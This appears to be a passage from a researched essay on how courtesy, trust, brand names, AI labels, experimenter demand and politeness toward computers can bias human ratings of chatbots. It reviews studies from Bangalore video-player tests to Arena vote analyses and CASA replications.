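A participant may see no difference but think it rude to tell a researcher that her work has achieved nothing. He may want to help, since people who take part in studies often hope that the study will succeed. In both cases he reports something other than his private judgement. (This is courtesy to a person. Whether people are also polite to a machine is a separate matter.)

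Trust in an expert can bias ratings even when raters report honestly what they see. If a computer scientist says she has been improving a video player, it is reasonable to expect her version to look better, and someone who sees each clip only once may then sincerely see an improvement that isn't there.

Status could have either effect. A driver may hide his view to avoid contradicting an educated foreigner, or he may doubt what he saw because he thinks she knows more than he does.

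Dell and colleagues lean towards thinking that participants meant what they said, because of the reasons they gave. One student said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate and less blur, though the clips were identical. A driver asked whether the player would come to market. Another participant said he had given his honest opinion and asked the interviewer not to be cross if it wasn't the right one.

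These comments are weaker evidence than they seem. The interviewer asked for a reason immediately after the choice, so anyone who had chosen her phone out of courtesy had to come up with one. The degraded clip also makes the sincere explanation somewhat less plausible, since trust would have had to make a coarse, jerky picture look better than a sharp one. Both motives probably played a part, but the study can't show how much each contributed.

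Whether courtesy or trust explains the result affects how much of it carries over to chatbots. Courtesy should weaken when a rater works alone at a screen, with nobody to be courteous to, but trust need not, because it only requires knowing who made the system.

### When the sponsor is a name on a web page

Klofstad, Boulianne and Basson (2010), in *Sponsor Prominence and Responses Patterns to an Online Survey*, tested whether seeing the sponsor's name alone affected how people responded to a survey about campus transport at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Staff and students received the request from either the transport department or the campus survey centre. The sponsor's prominence did not significantly affect how many people responded, but it did affect how many started the survey and then gave up.

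That result is only about who finishes, but it could matter for ratings. If people who dislike a company are more likely to abandon its feedback form, the average score will be too high even if everyone who completes the form is candid.

Two other experiments also examined people's answers and found that the sponsor's identity had little effect. In *Reaching Across the Political Aisle*, researchers recruited people on Facebook with advertisements that differed only in the sponsoring university, either New York University in a liberal state or the University of Mississippi in a conservative one. The sponsor had no significant effect on response rates or on the attitudes people expressed. In the other experiment, also online, some respondents saw a university named as the sponsor and others saw a marketing firm. The researchers found no sign that this changed careless answering, demand effects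 or socially desirable answers.

A sponsor's name on a screen seems to affect people's answers much less than an interviewer holding a phone. But neither university asked people to judge something it had made, as a chatbot company does. Dell and colleagues mention a closer parallel from Indonesia, where government workers in health centres tried to measure satisfaction and found that patients held back criticism. There the sponsor was asking about its own service, though the patients were also answering face to face.

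None of these studies covers people rating the sponsor's own product alone at a screen, which is how most ratings inside chatbot apps are made. The survey experiments give some reason to expect a small sponsor effect there, but that is still a guess.

### The same chatbot under different names

A company's name can shift a rating even if the rater isn't trying to please the company. Someone who rates a Gemini answer for an independent survey firm has no particular reason to please Google, but may still expect the answer to be good. This expectation can arise wherever the brand name appears, unlike deference to the developer, which depends on who will receive the rating.

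People have expectations of AI platforms they have never used. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it ranked it among their three most trusted AI platforms. The figure for Gemini was 60%. Claude had a weaker reputation among non-users than among its users. The paper's explanation is that less famous products must earn trust through use, but people who already trust Claude may also be more likely to try it.

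To test whether a name changes how people rate an answer, researchers have to hold the answer constant. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came close. They introduced a chatbot to 403 American adults as either DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. In both cases the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued for three rounds against each participant's position on government surveillance or social media.

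Before the conversation, participants trusted the good intentions and integrity of the supposedly Chinese model less, by 0.26 standard deviations, but expected the two models to be equally competent. Afterward, they rated both about equally objective, and the Chinese label had no detectable effect on how far the chatbot moved their opinions.

The researchers measured trust only before the conversation and objectivity only after it, so the results can't show whether the label stopped mattering once people had real output to judge. Both companies were also fictional. A real company's name could have a stronger effect, because people may have years of news and experience to associate with it.

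A model's reputation for quality may affect ratings more than its nationality. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), British participants chose between two versions of a fictional model, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Some also saw energy ratings, which favoured the three-star version and led many more people to pick it. Both versions were in fact GPT-4o mini. Among those who saw the energy ratings, the 68 who picked the three-star version reported a median satisfaction of 5.33, compared with 6.00 for the 105 who picked the five-star one. They also rated quality lower, with a median of 5.00 against 5.33.

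The paper attributes this to expectation and calls it a placebo effect. That is plausible, but participants chose their own version, and people who accept a weaker model to save energy may differ from people who don't. Random assignment to the stars would have shown whether expectation was the cause.

Kosch and colleagues assigned people at random, though their experiments involved word puzzles instead of chatbot answers. They told some participants that an AI system was adapting the puzzles to them, when nothing was. The description raised people's expectations of their own performance, and this effect persisted after the task. In the second experiment, everyone tried the puzzles with and without the supposed help. People also rated their performance higher when they believed they had it, but their error rates did not differ significantly. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not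 Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a later experiment with a different task, has a similar result in its title. These participants had no obvious reason to lie about their own performance, so an honest effect of expectation seems the better explanation.

High expectations can also lower ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read reviews of a video game before playing it. Good reviews raised players' ratings if the game lived up to them, but lowered their ratings if it disappointed. A famous name could therefore lower a chatbot's rating when its answer is poor.

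Knowing the model's name may have influenced users who angrily objected to GPT-5 and asked for its predecessor, GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that an anonymous developer then built, where visitors chose between the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. But the models differed in more than name, and the site had no version with the names showing, so we can't tell from its votes how much of the anger was about the name.

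Comparisons of how people rate real chatbots' answers with and without the brand names are hard to find. Pulse Labs' *When branding removed, GPT fans often prefer Bard responses* gives no figures for the claim in its title. (Bard was Google's chatbot before Gemini.) Fans of one chatbot would sometimes prefer another's answer even if brand names had no effect, so the claim is weak evidence of a brand effect without the same fans' ratings of the same answers under the correct names.

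Researchers have run the full comparison on language models that act as judges, with conflicting results. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored answers 8 to 10 percentage points higher for informativeness when the answers were falsely labelled with the judge's own name. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranking medical answers favoured their own, and revealing the names reduced that tendency by only about 8%. Neither result is a good guide to how people rate, because people have their own experience of the brands and may want to please someone.

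An experiment on human raters could separate deference from brand expectations by randomly varying the company name on the answer and whether the ratings go to that company or to an independent body. If raters are deferring, the name should affect ratings mainly when the company will see them, whereas if they are relying on the brand, it should have about the same effect in both cases. None of the experiments above varies both the name and who receives the ratings.

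### Text that carries an AI label

Researchers have most often tested labels that identify a text as machine-written without naming a company. These labels usually lower ratings.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises some of this work. Across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another study, 565 people found identical paintings less beautiful and less meaningful when they believed AI had made them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a similar result for emotional support. In that experiment, an AI wrote every response, but people found the ones labelled as human more empathetic.

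Telling people who wrote an answer can even reverse their preference. HSE, a Russian university, describes an experiment with real questions on subjects from politics to programming. People who didn't know the source were more likely to prefer the AI's answers to human ones. When people knew the source, their preferences shifted significantly towards the human answers.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when they were labeled "ChatGPT-generated". But the average relevance ratings all fell between 5.64 and 6.00 on a seven-point scale, so the label can't have changed them much. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated relationship advice from AI higher than advice from humans, however it was labeled.

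Part of the apparent penalty for AI may be a bonus for humans. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) included a condition with no label, which many such studies lack. People gave the writer of a comment an average rating of 3.91 when the label said a human had written it, 3.15 when it said AI, and 3.11 when there was no label. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. But readers without a label may have assumed that AI wrote the comment, in which case the 3.11 already included the penalty.

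It is unclear how much of the label's effect is misreporting. In *Label Effects*, eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the source label when deciding how far to trust a text. This suggests that the label influences people's judgement as they form it, before they edit what they report. Some participants may still have thought that preferring human work was the respectable answer.

This dislike probably matters less than the other two effects when raters compare chatbots. According to research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, people lose trust when they believe that only some of the material comes from AI. If both answers come from chatbots, the dislike should largely cancel out. This may also be why the plain AI notice that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made no detectable difference, since their participants presumably already knew they were dealing with AI. The label becomes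 a serious problem when raters compare a chatbot's answer with a doctor's or a teacher's.

### Which evaluations reveal the developer

People who click the thumbs-up icon in ChatGPT know whose product they are using. So do participants in a company's own user study. If a researcher from the company sits beside them, the situation has a lot in common with the Bangalore study, and a researcher who says "this is the version we've been working on" has more or less repeated the script used there.

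Some independent studies also show raters the systems' names. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 engineering students chose two of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to compare, knowing which was which. The names were deliberately left visible because students know the brands when they choose tools in practice. The study had no second group who didn't see the names, so it can't show how much the brands affected the results.

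Many public and commercial comparisons hide the models' names from raters. On Arena, visitors learn the two models' names only after they vote, so they can't judge a model by its reputation, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings, had 490 paid evaluators compare two OpenAI models as "Model A" and "Model B", and shuffled the labels for each conversation.

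Hiding a model's identity from raters can fail because a rater may ask the chatbot what it is. Arena discards votes where a model has revealed its identity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) nevertheless identified models there with a prompt designed to make them reveal who they were. The form of an answer can also reveal which system wrote it. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) displayed all answers in an identical layout, but treated its results for answers with citations as secondary because a system's choice of sources and citation style might reveal the vendor.

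Contractors who aren't told which model wrote an answer may still know, or guess from the instructions, which company is paying for the ratings. If they are comparing two answers from that company's models, wanting to please the company can't bias them toward either one unless something marks one as the new version. It can still lead them to give inflated scores on a 1-to-5 scale.

Hiding which model wrote an answer also doesn't remove people's expectations of chatbots in general. Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Measurable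 changes in the prompts did not explain the rise, which also appeared among returning voters. They concluded that people had become harder to satisfy as better models appeared. The voters didn't know whose answers they were reading, and there is no reason to think they were insincere.

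## Raters who are told what result is expected

A rater who can't tell which company built a chatbot may still guess what a study is supposed to show. Someone who rates a chatbot, is told it has been updated, and then rates it again will probably assume the second score should be higher. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) wrote that when participants in laboratory research take the same test twice with some treatment in between, even "the dullest college student" knows that the researcher expects a change.

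### Good subjects and difficult ones

Martin Orne, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, had noticed that people would carry on with boring or unpleasant tasks because an experimenter had asked them to. He reasoned that they wanted to help science and assumed the task must have a point. They tried to be "good subjects" by working out the hypothesis and behaving in a way that confirmed it. Orne called the clues to the hypothesis demand characteristics, and subjects could find them in campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the experimenter's manner.

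Some participants try to spoil the expected result. Scribbr's *Demand Characteristics*, a guide for students, calls this the "screw you" effect. Others care mostly about how they will be judged. If the hypothesis is that people like flattery, someone who fears looking vain has a reason to contradict it.

Nichols and Maner (2008), in *The good-subject effect*, found that participants who had heard the hypothesis tended to confirm it, though this depended on how they felt about the experiment or the experimenter. People who scored high on social desirability were less likely to confirm it. No participant admitted knowing the hypothesis when interviewed afterwards. If raters say at the end of a study that they did not guess its purpose, their denial is therefore weak evidence that they didn't.

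Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, add that participants may act on a wrong guess about the study's purpose. A rater might favour short answers because they think the developer wants brevity, when the study is about accuracy. Corneille and Lush also stress that cues can change what people really experience, so a demand effect is not always a response bias.

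### Pushing answers both ways

Researchers don't know how strongly the cues in an ordinary study affect its participants. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) therefore tell one random group that they expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. If both messages are stronger than the study's ordinary cues, the answer people would give with no wish to please should lie between the two groups' means.

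Let a be the average answer without any wish to please the researcher, and a_L the average in an ordinary study, where hidden cues may be at work. Let a₊ and a₋ be the averages in the groups that hear "high" and "low". The method needs two assumptions:

a₋ ≤ a_L ≤ a₊ and a₋ ≤ a ≤ a₊.

The condition on a_L rules out a group that, on average, defies the researcher. The condition on a requires the explicit messages to outweigh the hidden cues. If both hold, the hidden demand effect, a_L − a, can't be larger in either direction than the gap a₊ − a₋.

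De Quidt and colleagues derive these conditions from a model of a participant who thinks the researcher wants either high answers (h = 1) or low ones (h = −1). The participant picks the answer x that maximises

U(x) = v(x) + φ · x · E[h].

Here v(x) is how much the participant values the answer for its own sake, and φ is the strength of their wish to please the researcher. E[h], which runs from −1 to 1, is the participant's belief about the researcher's aim. A participant who has no idea what the researcher wants (E[h] = 0) or doesn't care (φ = 0) shows no demand effect.

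Suppose participants think there is a probability p_L that the study's ordinary cues reveal the researcher's aim, and that otherwise the cues are noise. They likewise give an explicit message a probability p_T. If the cues suggest "high" and the message is "low", the belief becomes

E[h] = (p_L − p_T) / (1 − p_L · p_T).

This is negative only if p_T is larger than p_L, so the message must be more convincing than the cues it opposes. If the message and the cues both suggest "high", the two minus signs become plus signs.

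Suppose an answer would average 5.0 on a 7-point helpfulness scale if raters had no wish to please the researcher. Suppose also that the wish to please shifts ratings in proportion to E[h], by half a point when raters are certain of the researcher's aim. If the ordinary cues suggest that the researcher wants high scores, with p_L = 0.3, a study without explicit messages finds a mean of 5.15. With explicit messages at p_T = 0.6, the "high" group averages 5.38 and the "low" group 4.82, so the true value lies between them. If raters hardly believe the messages (p_T = 0.2), the means are 5.24 and 5.05, so both bounds are above the true value.

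Telling raters "We expect people to find this answer helpful" reveals what the researcher wants, but it also hints that the answer is good, so a rater may sincerely revise their opinion. Most of the original tasks did not have this problem. De Quidt and colleagues assume that a message changes only beliefs about the researcher's aim, and they acknowledge that the bounds can fail otherwise. The method also leaves other biases in place. A rater who wants to look responsible will want to in both groups, so the bounds may not contain the rater's private judgement.

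### Stating an expectation and asking a favour

De Quidt and colleagues tried the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, most of them workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their weak message stated an expectation, such as "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will invest more" than usual. The stated expectation was true for both groups because the instructions included the message itself. Their strong message made a request: "You will do us a favor if you invest more than you normally would."

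The participants made simple economic decisions or did a dull task. The table gives the gap between the "high" and "low" groups in standard deviations for participants whose choices had real consequences.

| Task | Gap with weak messages | Gap with strong messages |
|---|---|---|
| Taking money now or more in a week | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Investing at known odds | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Investing at unknown odds | 0.17 | 0.46 |
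| Pressing keys for ten minutes, no bonus | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys for ten minutes, with a bonus | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Reporting coin flips, with pay for each "heads" | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Giving money to a stranger | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Offering a split that the other player can reject | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Setting the lowest split one would accept | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Entrusting money to another player | 0.08 | 0.56 |
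| Returning money to a player who entrusted it | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.61 |

Only the three largest gaps with weak messages were statistically significant, whereas all eleven gaps with strong messages were. Yet the two kinds of message were about equally good at changing what participants thought the researchers' hypothesis was. This suggests that knowing what the researcher expects is not enough to change people's responses much, and that a request for a favour gives them a motive to comply. However, the questions about beliefs offered only "high" or "low" as answers, so the strong messages may also have made people surer of their guess without this showing in their answers.

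Participants rarely did the opposite of what they were asked. In one experiment, they made the same decision twice, the second time with a strong message asking them to change it in a particular direction. About 65% moved in that direction, 30% didn't change their choice, and 5% went the other way.

People who made hypothetical choices responded to the messages about as much as people whose choices involved real money. This helps in judging how far the results apply to chatbot ratings, since a rater seldom gains or loses anything by choosing a 5 over a 6.

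The large effect of asking a favour may not be typical. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same request with 236 undergraduates, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people on Prolific. Participants put prices on lottery tickets, chose when to receive money and gave to a food bank. Compared with no request, the requests shifted the online groups' answers by only 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations in each direction, a gap of about 0.2 between "high" and "low". The students' answers shifted no more than that. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller than in the earlier study because the pool of Mechanical Turk workers had changed since 2016 and 2017, or because the studies differed in design or quality checks.

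### Which message a rater's situation resembles

None of these experiments involved rating a chatbot, but their results are easy to convert to points on a rating scale. If scores on a 7-point helpfulness scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average weak gap of 0.13 standard deviations is about 0.16 points, and a strong gap of 0.6 is about 0.72 points. A developer choosing between two versions of a model might well care about a difference of 0.3 points, which is larger than the weak gap but much smaller than the strong one.

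A voter on a public site sees two anonymous answers and isn't told which should win, so the cues there are probably weaker than even the weak message. A study participant who reads "we are testing whether our new training method makes answers more helpful" has received something very like the weak message. A developer who writes "we've worked hard on this version and hope you'll like it" comes close to asking a favour. The effect could be larger still in person, as the Bangalore study with the interviewer's "new player" suggests.

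Crowdworkers have an additional reason to care what a researcher wants, because they need good approval records. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) collected judgements of language model answers from 1,085 people on Prolific. It required raters to have a 99% approval rate and at least 500 accepted submissions, and to complete a training task with feedback on their ratings before they began. Such feedback can teach raters what to look for, as written guidelines do, but it also shows them which ratings the researchers like.

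The bounding experiments partly test this motive. Their Mechanical Turk workers also needed an approval rate above 95% and more than 500 completed tasks, but they responded about as strongly as members of a representative panel who took part in fewer studies. Approval records alone therefore don't seem to make people much more compliant.

The evidence applies less directly to a contractor who has worked for the same client for months. A World Bank blog post points out that participants in these experiments played for trivial sums, never met the researchers and had no future dealings with them, whereas people in development programmes may have received life-changing amounts of money and may think their answers affect whether they get more. A contractor who hopes for another assignment has something in common with the people in those programmes, so the weak message may understate the pressure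 on such a contractor.

### Whether online participants notice

Political scientists have tested the same worry in opinion surveys, which are closer to chatbot ratings than to games about money. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 survey participants. In one, participants read about a welfare recipient who was either an injured worker or a healthy man with no wish to work, and then said whether they would restrict access to welfare. The others concerned a white supremacist rally, the choice of news stories, a possible attack on a country developing nuclear weapons, and job applicants with stereotypically white or Black names.

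Before each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants its purpose. Depending on the survey, these participants got a hint, a plain statement of the hypothesis, or a statement that the researchers expected an effect in one direction or the other. Mummolo and Peterson then checked whether this information changed the treatment effect, such as the difference between answers about the injured worker and answers about the unmotivated man. Overall, they found no evidence that the information helped to confirm the hypotheses.

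The researchers also offered some participants an extra 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. Among Mechanical Turk workers, this raised the effect in the experiment about attacking another country by 14 percentage points and the effect in the welfare experiment by 5 points, though the second increase was only borderline significant. Even the bonus had no detectable effect in the samples from Qualtrics, a survey company.

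Some participants might have guessed the purpose without being told, in which case the ordinary results would already contain a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson checked this among people who took part in two experiments. In the second, the treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger for those who had correctly guessed the first experiment's hypothesis unaided than for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the difference was real and due entirely to demand, it would have raised the average effect only from about 18 points to 21.

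The social scientist Gaurav Sood, quoted in the blog post *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, argued more simply that the results were null because few people had taken in the hypothesis. When participants were later asked to pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven, about a third of those who had been told nothing chose correctly. Telling people the hypothesis raised that share by at most 25 percentage points, and mostly by 0 to 10 points in the Qualtrics samples. Some of the correct answers must also have been lucky guesses.

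A demand effect is hard to detect when stating the hypothesis makes only a few more participants aware of it. If the statement informs an extra 15% of participants, and knowing the hypothesis increases the treatment effect among them by 0.3 standard deviations, the average treatment effect rises by only 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations, which most studies would not detect.

The test of awareness is imperfect too. Some participants may have read the hypothesis, acted on it and then forgotten it, or pretended not to know it, like those Nichols and Maner interviewed. But Sood's explanation fits a result from the bounding experiments. On the representative panel, where about 65% of people failed an attention check, those who passed responded significantly more to the messages than those who failed. On Mechanical Turk, where only 10% failed, the estimate was too uncertain to establish a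 difference.

Mummolo and Peterson named inattention as one reason why demand effects might be rare. For judging whether an ordinary online survey is safe from demand effects, it hardly matters whether participants ignored the hypothesis or read it and didn't care, but the difference matters a great deal when the result is applied to raters who are paid to read carefully. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a small evaluation with 12 people from Prolific, included two attention checks per person and removed the data of anyone who failed them. This is sensible, but it also keeps the people most likely to notice what a study is about.

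Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) partly answered Sood in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They told a random subset of 2,254 Prolific participants a study's hypothesis and confirmed that this significantly changed what people believed the hypothesis was. The participants then shared money with a stranger, judged a moral dilemma or went through an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Being told the hypothesis had no detectable effect on what they did, judged or felt. The moral dilemma is the task most like rating harm, because it asks for an opinion with no correct answer. But a significant change in beliefs can be small, so inattention may also explain part of this result.

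The wider literature does find an effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately told participants what to expect or otherwise made the hypothesis explicit. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), which is a quarter of a point on the helpfulness scale above.

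The effect varies widely between studies. The meta-analysis predicts that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations in favour of the hypothesis to 0.46 against it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. Subtracting the average effect of 0.21 standard deviations from a set of chatbot ratings as a correction would therefore be a mistake, since in some studies it would increase the error.

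De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reviewed the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and concluded that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. All three helped run the experiments on economic decisions described above, so they know the evidence well but are not outsiders to the dispute. Their conclusion is reasonable for experiments that use the usual precautions, such as anonymity, neutral wording and giving each participant only one version of the task, but a company's user study may use none of these.

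### A null effect on differences can hide a shift in level

The surveys by Mummolo and Peterson concern differences between groups, and an equal bias on both sides cancels out, as it does in a pairwise comparison. If knowing the purpose of the welfare experiment had made everybody 5 points more willing to restrict welfare, their test would have found nothing. De Quidt and colleagues write the general case as follows, with 1 and 0 for the two versions of a task:

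observed difference = true difference + (demand effect in version 1 − demand effect in version 0).

Suppose that raters' private opinions of helpfulness average 4.6 for an old chatbot and 4.9 for a new one. The study's introduction makes clear that the researchers hope people will find chatbots useful, and this adds half a point to every rating. The reported means are then 5.1 and 5.4. The difference of 0.3 is still correct, but a company that requires an average of at least 5 for release would release the new chatbot even though raters' private opinions of it average only 4.9.

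For this reason, a null result for treatment effects is reassuring about comparisons between models, but much less so about satisfaction scores or the share of outputs that raters call harmful. The bounding experiments are a better guide to those because they measured the level of people's answers directly. They suggest that a stated expectation changes that level slightly and that a request can change it a good deal.

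Demand effects can distort even a comparison between two chatbots. On a 7-point scale, a rater who already wants to give the new chatbot a 7 can't go higher to please the researcher, but can still raise the old one from 5 to 6, which shrinks the reported difference. The effects also differ between the chatbots if raters know which one is supposed to win. The bounding method can allow for this by assuming that demand effects push the two chatbots' ratings in opposite directions. The smallest plausible difference is the new chatbot's mean among raters told that low ratings are expected, minus the old one's mean among raters told that high ratings are expected. Swapping the two groups of raters gives the largest.

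With the weak gap of 0.16 points for each chatbot, the true lead behind an observed lead of 0.30 could be between 0.14 and 0.46, so the new chatbot is still better. With the strong gap of 0.72, it could be between −0.42 and 1.02, so either chatbot could be better. In the key-pressing task, a bonus increased effort by 0.69 standard deviations. The bounds were 0.67 to 0.75 with weak messages and 0.23 to 1.21 with strong ones. Both ranges are above zero, so the conclusion that bonuses increase effort holds even with strong messages.

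Raters' wish to please is most likely to change the result of a comparison when the models are nearly equal. Winichakul and colleagues asked for higher answers in one version of a task and lower answers in the other, to see whether a dishonest researcher could change the conclusion. They never erased or reversed a real difference. But where the true difference was close to zero, they produced a false one in both online samples, each of which had more than 700 people, enough to make a tiny shift statistically significant. Developers often compare nearly equal models using many more ratings than that. If the raters know which model is new, a small wish to please could change which one wins.

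## Politeness towards the chatbot being rated

Demand effects depend on what a researcher seems to hope for. But the chatbot itself can also ask for feedback, and people may be polite to it even if they don't care what its developer wants. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that "people are polite to those who ask questions about themselves". For example, readers would tell an author who phoned them that the book was fine, but might be more critical if someone else called. Reeves and Nass claimed that people follow the same rule with computers.

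### A computer tutor that collected its own ratings

In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) report two experiments with 30 participants each. Participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance, answering on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. The computer communicated by text in the first experiment and by voice in the second.

In the text experiment described in Heyselaar (2023), *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, a computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit each participant, and then set a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. Everyone saw the same facts, and the computer told everyone that they had answered the same eight questions correctly. After each question, the program praised its own teaching with comments such as "this computer performed extremely well", which made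 it obvious what a polite rating would be. The researchers otherwise kept the machine as impersonal as they could, with no face, no name and no use of "I". Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "friendly" and "accurate".

In both experiments, people who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings than the other two groups. In the text experiment, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the identical one next door. Ratings on the same computer also varied less from person to person. The researchers took this as a sign of dishonesty, because people who hide different opinions behind the same polite answer will give more similar ratings.

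The participants were experienced computer users who knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Reeves and Nass attribute their behaviour to evolution. They argue that for most of human history only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially, so people automatically show the same manners to anything that gives similar cues. Nass and Moon (2000) rejected two other explanations: that people believe computers are like humans, and that people treat them socially on purpose.

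If the politeness is automatic, raters may not notice it, so it is unclear whether they misreport their opinion or form a kinder one. The effect could also have explanations other than politeness. For example, someone still sitting at the tutor may remember its good points more easily than someone who has just moved to another room.

The bigger problem is that each group had only ten people. The reported test statistic implies a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations between the two computers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.6. An effect that large would be remarkable in social psychology, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The second experiment offers some reassurance, but the same researchers ran it and its groups were just as small.

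### Manners towards people and machines

Neither experiment included a human tutor, so they can't show whether people are as polite to a computer as to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) made a comparison of this kind in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, putting 40 students through a mock job interview over loudspeakers. All the students heard the same recorded questions, in a voice distorted so that it could pass for a person or a machine. Half believed the interviewer was human, and half believed it was an artificially intelligent program.

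A hidden camera filmed the students, and two judges coded the recordings without knowing whether each student thought the interviewer was a human or a computer. Students who thought it was human smiled during 13% of the questions and filled silences during 47%. Students who thought it was a computer smiled during 8% and filled silences during 28%. Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that the students did more impression management for a human.

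The students' ratings of the interviewer did not follow this pattern. They rated the interviewer as more likeable and more expert if it had just offered them the job, whether or not they thought it was human. The study had less than a 30% chance of detecting a difference on some of these measures, so it doesn't show that people are equally polite to both kinds of interviewer. The experimenter also handed out the rating forms, so no student had to tell the interviewer what they thought of it.

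Other experiments also found that people make less social effort for machines. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found that people in a text conversation behaved more socially when they believed their partner was human. In *One size fits all?* (2026), participants were less considerate towards robots than towards people. These results don't refute Nass and colleagues, because people could be less polite to a computer than to a person and still rate the computer higher when it asks for the rating.

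### Repeating the experiment

Heyselaar's study is the closest replication of the text experiment. It left out the paper questionnaire and compared ratings given on the tutor's own computer with ratings given on the other computer, using 132 participants with an average age of 23. The average rating was 5.7 on both computers, and ratings on the tutor's computer were no more alike than ratings on the other one.

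This is strong evidence against an effect of the original size, but it doesn't rule out a small one. With groups of 74 and 58 people, the data are still compatible with a true difference of about a third of a standard deviation. That is about 0.4 points on the 7-point helpfulness scale from the earlier examples, which is enough to matter to a developer.

Heyselaar thinks that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. In the early 1990s, few people had seen a computer do anything that resembled social behaviour. Heyselaar also suggests that today's participants may assume all computers are connected and so have been polite on both machines. Ratings given on the second computer were about as high as those given on the tutor itself in the 1990s, but the match could easily be a coincidence because the two studies took place in different countries three decades apart.

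Age may also affect politeness. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer respond to computers as social beings, but that older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The proposed reason is that younger people have grown used to social cues from machines. If so, Heyselaar's young participants were the least likely to be polite, and a chatbot's older users may rate it more generously than its younger ones.

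Experiments with other devices have mostly failed to find the effect. In Germany, 108 people learned facts from a smartphone and then rated it on the same phone, on another phone of the same model or on their own phone. Ratings given on the first two did not differ significantly. Ratings given on people's own phones were lower than those given on the phone they had learned from, which could mean that people are franker on a familiar device, or that they favour their own phone over a stranger's.

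The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 study. The attempt used robots, and FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?* records it as a failure. In the experiment, 107 students chatted with a humanoid robot for about 90 seconds and then rated it aloud. The robot's average likeability rating was 3.05 out of 5 when it asked the questions itself, 2.78 when a different robot asked them and 3.09 when a tablet did, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The conversation was short and harmless, so the students may have had little criticism to hold back.

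*Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022) did find the effect with a smart speaker. In the study, 100 students talked to an Amazon Echo and rated it twice, once aloud to the device and once on a form on a separate computer. They gave it higher ratings when answering the device itself. Half of them had never used a voice assistant, which fits Heyselaar's idea about novelty. However, politeness to the Echo is only one possible explanation, because the students spoke one set of ratings and typed the other, and survey respondents also tend to give rosier answers aloud than on a web form.

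### What counts as the same chatbot

A desktop computer in the 1990s was self-contained, so users who moved to the next room left it behind. A chatbot runs in a distant data centre, and the same assistant appears on a user's phone and laptop. According to *Computers are social actors* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that people using cloud services judge the company providing the service rather than the machine in front of them. An experiment with 72 people also suggests this. Changing the computer made no significant difference to ratings, but changing the website shifted them by about half a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from almost zero to almost one.

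Repeating the old design with a chatbot on two laptops would therefore prove little. A better test would have the chatbot ask one group to rate the conversation, and have another group answer the same questions on a form unconnected to the chatbot or its developer.

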